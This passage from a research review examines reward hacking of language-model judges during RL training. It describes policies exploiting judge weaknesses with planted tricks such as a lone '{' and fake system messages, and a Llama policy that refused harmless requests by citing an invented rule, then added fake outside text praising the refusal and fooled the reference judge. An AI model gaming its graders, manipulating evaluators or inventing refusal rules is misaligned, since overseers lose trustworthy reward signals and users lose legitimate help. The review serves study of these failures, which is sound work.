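Judges start with different false-positive rates, so a raw rate of, say, 80 percent could mean a large change for one judge and a small one for another. Wang therefore used the *fooled fraction*,

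h = (FPR − FPR₀) ÷ (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate at the start and FPR the rate later on. The denominator is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected at first, so h is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang set the bar for acceptance separately in each pairing, at the score that 80 percent of correct answers initially reached.

The 3B Qwen judge at first accepted 26.5 percent of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers. In steps 101 to 150 it accepted 86 percent. The fooled fraction was then

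h = (0.86 − 0.265) ÷ (1 − 0.265) = 0.595 ÷ 0.735 = 0.81

The *plateau* is the average of h over steps 101 to 150 and measures how much the policy fools the judge. The *onset*, which measures how soon it does so, is the first step at which h reaches a set threshold, 0.5 or 0.3, and stays there for two successive five-step windows.

### More acceptance without more accuracy

In DeepMind's baseline, accuracy rose to a peak before it fell, but Wang found no such peak. The judges accepted a growing share of held-out answers in all 11 pairings where acceptance was recorded, but accuracy, averaged over each pairing's runs, never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. With the 3B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy, acceptance rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. The same policy's accuracy ended much lower with the weakest judges, at 9 percent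 with the 1.5B Qwen judge and 2 percent with the 1B OLMo judge.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted seem to contain ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer. Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the parser had marked wrong and the judges had accepted. The first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 of them and an arithmetic slip in 54. They found no answers that impersonated a judge or used nonsense strings.

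A control that used the reference answers as the reward shows how much of the missing progress was due to the judge. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller policy's accuracy had risen by 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. The larger policy therefore learned less with the judges than it could have, but the smaller one might not have learned much in 150 steps from any reward.

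Accuracy on the training problems rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a trainer who looked only at that measure would have missed the lack of progress. The policy picks its words partly at random during training, but on the held-out test it always picks the most likely word. Wang checked four of the pairings with a rise and found that the policy had mostly become less random, so its sampled answers moved closer to the ones it already gave on the test. The same thing happened when the reward came from the reference answers.

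### Depth and speed

Before running the 3B Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons to test whether the judge's lead over the policy matters more than its ability. Each comparison is between two judge-policy pairings, and the pairing with the larger lead has the weaker judge.

| Pair | Policy | Judge | Capability gap | AUC | Onset (h ≥ 0.5) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | step 26 | 0.82 |
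| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | step 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | step 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | step 37 | 0.65 |

The judge with the larger lead failed 3.5 times sooner in pair 1 and 1.9 times sooner in pair 2. According to the gap account, it should have lasted at least as long. At the lower threshold it still failed sooner, but by less (2.6 and 1.6 times).

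Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The plateau's correlation with the capability gap was −0.30. Onset correlated at 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap. AUC looks like a better predictor than the gap of both plateau and onset, but only its correlation with the plateau has an interval that excludes zero.

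Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. Across families, size was a poor guide. Three judges of almost the same size graded the 0.5B policy with very different results:

| Judge | AUC at the start | Plateau | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 89% |

The OLMo judge held up no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size, which had a plateau of 0.82. AUC ranks the three judges correctly but gives little idea of how far apart they are. Llama and OLMo differ by only 0.013 in AUC but by 0.18 in plateau.

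### What the pairings leave open

Twelve pairings are too few to establish statistically whether the judge's ability or its lead matters more. Wang's gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant for each policy, so with only two policies the two measures largely move together. The 95% intervals for the difference between their correlations include zero for both plateau and onset. These intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and policies.

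AUC also depends partly on the policy. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 3B Qwen judge, for example, scored 0.808 on them and 0.844 on the smaller policy's. The better policy's mistakes were apparently harder to tell from its correct answers. A judge's measured ability can therefore fall just because the policy has improved, which is close to what the gap account describes.

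Only one judge, a 0.6B Qwen3 model, was smaller than the policy it graded. It solved 58.5 percent of the held-out problems, and the 1.5B policy solved 61 percent. Wang compared it with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, which had a slightly lower AUC on the same policy. The policy fooled the smaller judge no sooner, as h reached 0.3 at step 18 with that judge and at step 17 with the larger one. Both plateaus were above 0.96, which left almost no room for a difference in how thoroughly the policy fooled each judge. The comparison is also limited because the smaller judge belonged to another model family, used a different chat format, and was only slightly worse than the policy at solving the problems.

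Wang's results therefore don't refute the claim of Kenton and colleagues, whose policy far surpassed its judge on much harder problems. But the results do show that a lead over the policy does little to keep a judge reliable. A judge can stay ahead of a weak policy by Wang's measure and still come to approve nearly all of the policy's mistakes within a few dozen training steps.

Some evidence for the gap account comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of judge and policy separately and used a 32B model as the reference judge of the stories. Under a fixed 4B judge that reasoned before its verdict, larger policies peaked earlier, as the gap account predicts. The 8B policy's quality peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy's near step 320, while two smaller policies were still close to their best when the run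 ended near step 460.

The 8B policy, however, didn't peak until step 450 under a 4B judge that gave its verdict directly, and it reached the highest quality in the experiment. The judge had half as many parameters as the policy in both cases, so relative size alone can't explain the early decline. Larger judges still helped when a 4B policy was trained on direct verdicts, with quality rising up to the largest judge, at 14B. The reference judge also gave direct verdicts and came from the same model family, so it may have favored policies trained by judges like itself.

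### Predicting the failure before training

If a judge's ability at the start helps predict its later failure, a trainer could screen judges before using computing time on a run. Wang tested eight candidate predictors. The calibration slope, which measures how quickly the chance that an answer is correct rises with the judge's raw score, did best on the first eight pairings. Its correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC (with signs adjusted so that higher is better).

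Wang then locked the prediction formula and trained the smaller policy against three new judges. The slope correctly ordered two of the three pairs of judges, while AUC correctly ordered all three. The slope's average error in predicting the plateau was 0.188, about twice AUC's 0.095. A random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test was inconclusive, but it gave no reason to prefer the slope. The slope seems to reflect a scale that differs between model families.

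Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had more success predicting the type of failure. They trained models with about four billion parameters to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. A program can compute which facts matter to each decision, so they could score explanations exactly and compare these scores with those given by deliberately flawed verifiers.

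Before training, they measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. For answers that are either right or wrong, this equals 1 minus the AUC. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant additions. Its selection error was 0.208, and its scores were too high. In one late example, the policy cited eight facts where three were enough. By the end of training, the verifier's score had reached 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.09 and slightly low scores did no measurable harm in its single run.

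The size of the damage was much harder to predict. In the original setup, the policy trained with the verifier that ignored irrelevant facts scored 0.218 points lower than one trained on the exact score. In ten replications with other software, models and settings, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. They found that the policy's competence mattered. When they gave one model more supervised training first, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and its gap under the same verifier grew from 0.017 to 0.087. The weaker version may not have been able to carry out the hack reliably.

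### Which loophole the policy finds first

A policy can only be rewarded for a trick that it produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) based a prediction on this. For each known trick, they multiplied the policy's *propensity*, the share of its answers that use the trick, by the judge's false-positive rate on the trick and by the 256 answers in each training step. The product is the trick's *exposure*, the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards it.

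Lyu and colleagues studied 14 tricks, including an answer that contains only "{", one that contains only the words "Thought process:", and a fake system message. Several judges accepted such strings, even though they had the reference answer and only needed to compare it with the policy's. To get the false-positive rates, the researchers submitted each trick to each judge on 471 problems. To get the propensities, they sampled thousands of answers from each starting policy.

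The policy, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, almost never used these tricks by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers contained one. So Lyu and colleagues planted all 14 tricks in its supervised training data, each in 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They trained three starting policies and rotated the rates among them so that each trick appeared at all three rates. This let them vary how prone the policy was to use each trick independently of what the judges accept.

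They then ran 36 training runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three runs without planted tricks. A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. The first trick to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2.

Six further runs tested the idea with fewer planted examples. Each starting policy saw only two tricks, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of its examples, and Lyu and colleagues chose them so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. Two of these runs, both with the same judge, show the arithmetic:

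| Run | Trick | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | First to take hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | yes, step 60 |
| 1 | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| 2 | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | yes, step 60 |
| 2 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

In run 1 the judge accepted the losing trick more often, and in run 2 the policy used the losing trick more often. Exposure correctly predicted the winning trick in all six runs, and each onset fell within the range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand. They also repeated four earlier runs with a rule blocking one trick. Exposure predicted the next winner in three of these, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none.

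These results suggest that a judge's general ability matters less than its particular weaknesses. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original, at 97.9 against 93.3 percent. But it accepted a lone "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, a trick took hold in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in only one with the original. A larger judge wasn't always harder to fool either. A Qwen3.6 judge with 35 billion parameters accepted "{" on 85 percent of problems, while a specialized judge with half a billion parameters accepted each trick at most 0.4 percent of the time.

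Every successful exploit occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all answers to these problems, so an accepted trick was one of the few accepted answers in its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. Hard problems can restore the influence of a programmatic check in a hybrid reward, but they make hacking more likely when a judge supplies the whole reward.

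Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted tricks, the other trick later replaced it because the judge accepted that trick more often. A trainer on a long run would have to repeat the audit as the policy's behavior changes.

The method also needs a list of tricks to look for, and the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's experiment would be hard to list. The 0.5B policy also produced them without anyone planting them. By a rough estimate from Wang's figures, the 3B Qwen judge was already accepting about 13 wrong solutions among the policy's 64 answers in each early step.

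## Judges that reason before scoring: the Meta and Yale experiment

The judges in Wang's experiment answered Yes or No without working through the problem. A judge that reasons first might catch a wrong sum or an empty argument that a judge that answers immediately would miss, and judges that reason tend to do better on fixed test sets. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale University published an experiment on whether this advantage carries over to a long training run. They trained policies on general user requests, using judges that either reasoned before scoring or scored immediately.

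On the usual measure, scores from a much larger reference judge, the policies trained by the reasoning judges did well and those trained by the other judges did poorly. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the policy had learned to deceive the reference judge too.

### One teacher for every judge

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. It read a request and an answer, reasoned about them and gave a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as the standard of quality, as Gao and colleagues had done with their "gold" reward model. They used it to label the data that the training judges learned from, and later to evaluate the policies, but never to supply the reward.

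The training judges were smaller Qwen3 models that learned to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned from labeled examples to output a score directly.

The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained in two stages. The first was *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The judges learned from about 164,000 examples to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score. In the second stage, they wrote their own reasoning and received a reward through GRPO when their score matched gpt-oss-120b's. A program can check whether two scores match, so this stage needed no further judge. The researchers stopped at 8 billion parameters because reasoning judges take more compute to train and run.

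The researchers trained three policy models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps, with the judge's score as the reward. The judge's instructions already contained defenses against manipulation, based on tricks the researchers had seen in preliminary runs. These included markers showing where the answer began and ended, and a rule to treat any answer written to win a high score as very poor.

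### Close agreement on a fixed test set

The researchers first measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on answers from a fixed test set. They used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The researchers multiply the result by 100.

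Without training, the 14B model agreed poorly with the reference judge when it scored without reasoning first, at 41.73. Fine-tuning raised its agreement to 87.82, so its remaining disagreement was about 12 percent of the level expected by chance. The fine-tuned reasoning judges reached 85.94 at 4B and 89.34 at 8B. Fine-tuning had nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of judge, and a trainer who went by agreement alone would have picked the 14B non-reasoning judge over the 4B reasoning judge.

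### Opposite results in training

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from their own judge on test prompts. The reference judge's score rose at first and then fell, and by the end every policy was hacking severely. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Wang similarly found that the larger judge in a model family is harder to fool.

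These runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the researchers tried adding one, using the 14B judge and the Llama policy. They tested four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and the policy hacked the judge at all of them. Gao and colleagues had likewise found no measurable benefit from such a penalty.

Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to the maximum reward, but this time the reference judge's score rose as well. It rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A trainer watching the two curves would not have seen them diverge and could have mistaken the late speedup for a breakthrough.

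The researchers suggest that the policies needed this long to discover an effective strategy. That fits the idea of exposure, the number of times per step that a judge rewards a given trick. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, a trick took hold after the judge had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times, and the wait was almost inversely proportional to the trick's initial exposure. A trick that needs 400 rewards would take at most 100 steps if it starts at four rewards per step, but up to 800 if it starts at one reward every two steps. The wait is shorter in practice because each reward makes the trick more common.

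A later trick can displace the first, so a policy might also spend hundreds of steps making modest gains before a rarer trick that earns more reward takes over. This explanation remains a conjecture because the Meta and Yale team didn't measure how often its policies tried each trick.

### Answers that deceived the reference judge

The researchers looked most closely at the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. It declined harmless requests by citing an invented rule. It then added text that confirmed the rule and praised the refusal, and presented this text as if it came from outside the answer. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

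In one example, a user asked for a short essay about personal habits. The policy's answer contained no essay, but the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave it 9 out of 9. In its reasoning, the judge considered whether the answer contained adversarial content and concluded that it didn't. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions planted in the text it reads, but that training evidently wasn't enough here.

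The researchers then tried to fix the reference judge's prompt. They changed its format, wording and structure, added rules aimed at this strategy, and moved rules into the system message, which the model should give higher priority. The judge still failed to detect the pattern.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests and 500 harder ones, mostly about software and mathematics. The benchmark uses different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model instead of scoring it. The results below include the benchmark's standard adjustment for style, and 50 means that a model does as well as the baseline. The last row shows a policy from a later experiment in which the judge compared answers in pairs.

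| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama policy, 4B scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama policy, 8B pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |

An eight-billion-parameter model that had learned to manipulate its judge finished just behind o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2025. In creative writing, both Llama policies ranked above GPT-4.1, the model doing the judging. Without the style adjustment, the pairwise policy scored 99.2 and 97.2, well ahead of o3 in both categories. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did much worse on the benchmark despite training with the same judges, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

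### Why agreement between judges isn't proof of quality

Trainers usually look for hacking by comparing the training judge with a stronger reference judge. Suppose a poor answer deserves 2 points and the training judge gives it 9. If the reference judge gives it 3, the difference of 6 points is a clear warning. If the reference judge also gives it 9, the difference is zero, as it would be for an excellent answer.

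A falling reference score during training is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a rising score is much weaker evidence that all is well. This is also true of metrics that use a panel instead of a single reference judge, because the panel's members may all accept the same bad answer.

In this experiment, a person could have found the problem by reading a few answers, but in a real run the evidence may be less obvious. The answer the researchers print comes from step 1,100, after the sharp rise, and they don't establish how much of the slow improvement before step 700 was genuine. A trainer who read samples only in the first half of the run might have found nothing unusual.

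### What made the reasoning judges different

Further experiments tested which part of the reasoning judges' training had raised the reference score. The table compares the larger judges that scored answers one at a time.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | rises, then falls |
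| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | hacking, as without reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | hacking, as without reasoning |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | more severe hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | high and rising |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | high and rising |

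Distillation was essential. When the researchers trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, agreement at 4B fell by less than one point. But policies trained with these judges scored well only with their own judge, just like policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Writing out its reasoning evidently doesn't make a judge safer if it has learned only to reach the right score.

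The researchers also tried to pass on the teacher's standards by having gpt-oss-120b write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, for each request. The 14B non-reasoning judge used these rubrics both when it learned to score and when it supplied the reward. Rubrics raised the untrained 14B model's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90. They raised the fine-tuned judge's agreement to 89.72, the highest in the table, but the policies still hacked the judge. The rubrics listed what to look for but didn't show the judge how the teacher applied those criteria to an answer.

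Longer reasoning helped too. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b reason at three levels of effort and distilled each into an 8B judge. These judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average before scoring. With the low-effort judge, the policies reached high rewards sooner and hacked more severely. Part of the difference may come from the data, because the low-effort judge learned from about 125,000 examples, compared with 165,000 at medium effort.

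The judge's size also mattered. Policies trained with the distilled 1.7B judge reached a higher peak than those trained with the non-reasoning 1.7B judge but still declined afterward. A Qwen3-4B model that reasoned but had not been fine-tuned as a judge soon gave high rewards, but the policies trained with it improved little when scored by the reference judge.

Three judges in the table have almost the same agreement, between 85.94 and 85.99, but the policies trained with them fared very differently. Agreement on ordinary answers is apparently a poor predictor of how a judge will score the unusual answers that appear after hundreds of steps of optimization.

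One plausible explanation is that copying the teacher's reasoning may remove many of the errors that only the student judge makes, so the policy gets more of its reward from errors that student and teacher share. When a policy exploits an error that only the student makes, the reference judge marks the answer down and the trainer sees the two judges' scores diverge. The policy found the weaknesses of gpt-oss-120b without ever receiving a score from it, and the 4B judge that had copied the model's reasoning seems to have served as a stand-in. On this account, a policy can still hack a judge that imitates the reference judge more closely, and the hacking is harder to detect.

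The researchers conclude that detailed supervision of the judge's reasoning can be critical. That conclusion holds for the reference score, but their own inspection gives little reason to think that the highest-scoring policies were better for users.

### Comparing answers in pairs

The researchers also trained 8B judges to choose the better of two answers. After fine-tuning, the non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0 percent of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8 percent. During policy training, each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other answers in its group.

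This method takes a lot of compute because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Scoring eight answers separately takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Training took about six times as long as with a scoring judge, so the researchers ran no larger experiments of this kind.

It also hides progress, because every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is the same however good the answers are. To measure progress, the researchers compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

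The results matched those of the scoring judges. With the non-reasoning judge, the policy hacked severely. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with the reference judge, again by learning manipulative answers, and came close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark. Kenton and colleagues had also found that showing a judge two solutions led to faster hacking, so neither experiment offers much support for using comparison as a safeguard.

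### The opposite ranking in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues also compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges in their experiment on stories, but got the opposite ranking. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed better with the reference judge on a fixed test set. But in seven of eight matched settings, the non-reasoning judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating. The peaks differed by 126 Elo points on average, enough for the higher-rated policy to win about 67 percent of comparisons. After their peaks, the policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained by non-reasoning judges.

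Training the judge further didn't always help either. One version of their 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2 percent of pairs and a later version on 82.3 percent, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

The judges' training may explain much of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning and no distilled reasoning, a method that also failed at Meta and Yale. Their reference judge gave direct verdicts, so there was no reasoning to copy. In both experiments, the judges that did best had learned to imitate the reference judge's method, which was to reason first at Meta and Yale and to answer directly in Raychev and colleagues' experiment.

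The rankings may therefore partly measure resemblance to the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models could contribute, but they did not test this. They asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, and it preferred the story from the direct-judge run 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 percent of the top-rated policy's stories opened with the same line, so the reference judge again rated formulaic answers highly.

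The two experiments also differ in other ways. Raychev and colleagues trained on stories alone, used a different training algorithm and measured about 460 steps. At Meta and Yale, the sharp rise began only after step 700, so a comparison that stopped at step 460 would have missed it.

### Stronger judges or one teacher's blind spots?

The Meta and Yale result is strong evidence against using a teacher model to check judges that learned from it. Every training judge learned from gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers then used to evaluate which policies had improved. The result is weaker evidence against stronger judges in general, because the reasoning judges that supplied the reward had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, no more than the Llama policy. The researchers didn't train a policy directly against gpt-oss-120b or an unrelated judge of similar strength.

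Still, the Llama policy fooled the reference judge without training on its scores, even though the judge had about 15 times as many parameters. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge, so they may share weaknesses. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over Arena-Hard's other standard judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1's versions are more clearly identified. As a result, they don't report whether a judge from another developer would have detected the deception.

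Evidence from mathematics suggests that other models can share some of a teacher's blind spots. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4B Qwen3 model on grade-school problems using its own verdicts as the reward, then showed its wrong answers to other judges. A 14B Qwen3 judge accepted 77 percent of them, up from 57 percent before training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to agree accepted 65 percent on average over three runs, up from 44 percent. The judges already shared many errors before training, and training made the shared errors more common.

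Zhou also found that the way a judge reasons can matter more than its size. When the 4B judge was told to recompute the answer and reject doubtful ones, it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2 percent. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, but in the first, that answer apparently influenced its calculation.

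That remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and the two answers can be matched exactly. On a coding task, it made a 1.7B judge worse because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. The Meta and Yale policies answered open-ended requests, where two good essays may share almost no sentences. The policies also hacked the 14B judge that had rubrics in advance, so having a judge commit to criteria before reading the answer may not prevent hacking.

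## Rubric-graded training in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained the same policy on medical and scientific questions with one of two judges supplying the reward. One was gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge from the Meta and Yale experiment, and the other was much weaker. They checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. The stronger judge prevented most of the hacking that came from grading errors. But when the panel models compared answers without seeing the grading criteria, they preferred the ones the policy had written before this training.

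### How a rubric becomes a reward

A single overall score gives a trainer little idea of why a judge liked an answer, so many developers attach a rubric to each question. The judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

Undesirable criteria carry negative weights, but the formula uses their absolute values. Suppose a user who takes medicine for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe (the rubric here is invented). The answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and recommends asking a pharmacist, but doesn't mention that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs.

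| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood-pressure drugs | 5 | not met | met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 | met | met |
| Recommends more than the dose on the label | −2 | not met | not met |

The strict judge's marks give (0 + 3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5, and the lenient judge's give (5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 1, so one generous verdict doubles the reward. But the rubric shows where the two judges disagree, so researchers can trace a rise in reward to individual verdicts.

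### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that already followed instructions, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Because these models come from three developers, they are less likely to share a blind spot than a teacher and its students.

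To choose the training judges, they had several models grade the untrained policy's answers and compared the verdicts with the panel's majority vote.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

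The "wrongly credited" columns give the share of all criteria that the judge accepts but the panel rejects. The false-positive rate is higher because its denominator includes only the criteria that the panel rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as the strong judge and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one. GPT-4o-mini is a cheap OpenAI model that many trainers use as a judge.

They also compared the models' grading with that of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge (gpt-oss-120b) about 80, and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) about 75. On this measure the strong judge was as good as the models checking it, so when they disagree, the judge isn't necessarily wrong. The weak judge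 was only about five points behind, a modest difference compared with what happened in training.

### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

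exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is the calculation for four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 200 | Judge, step 225 | Panel models accepting it, step 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| B | 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| C | 4 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
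| D | 2 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |

The judge newly credits A, B and D, which have a total weight of 10. Of these three, the whole panel rejects only A, which has a weight of 5, so the rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 percent. C is also an error, but it is left out because the judge had already credited it at step 200. D doesn't count as an error because one panel model accepts it, which makes the measure conservative.

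The policy writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria change from "not met" to "met" by chance. This probably explains part of the high rates at the start of training, and it makes how the rate changes during a run more informative than its level. The rate can also rise because genuine gains become rarer, even if the number of errors stays the same.

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The judge's reward kept rising sharply, but the panel's reward, calculated with the same formula, did not. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357, then leveled off.

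With gpt-oss-120b, the judge's reward and the panel's stayed close together. The exploitation rate ranged from 15 to 21 percent in medicine and from 19 to 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. However, the medical run with the 7B policy lasted about 475 steps, and the manipulative strategy in the Meta and Yale experiment began to spread quickly only after step 700. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

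They repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, but the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The weak judge didn't fail noticeably faster with a more capable policy, which fits Wang's finding that a judge's ability matters more than its lead over the policy.

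### Scores on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 of these conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
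| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. Its peak gain was three quarters of the best gain under the strong judge, so the weak judge was useful for a while. But the improvement's end could not be detected from the weak judge's reward.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to explain each of 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit, and grouped the explanations into three kinds. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that covered only some of them, as in the ibuprofen example. The judge did this even though its instructions were to require every part.

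In another 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer never stated, either by inferring a claim from the context or by accepting a recommendation without the explanation the criterion required. In the remaining 29 percent, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or any statement on the right topic.

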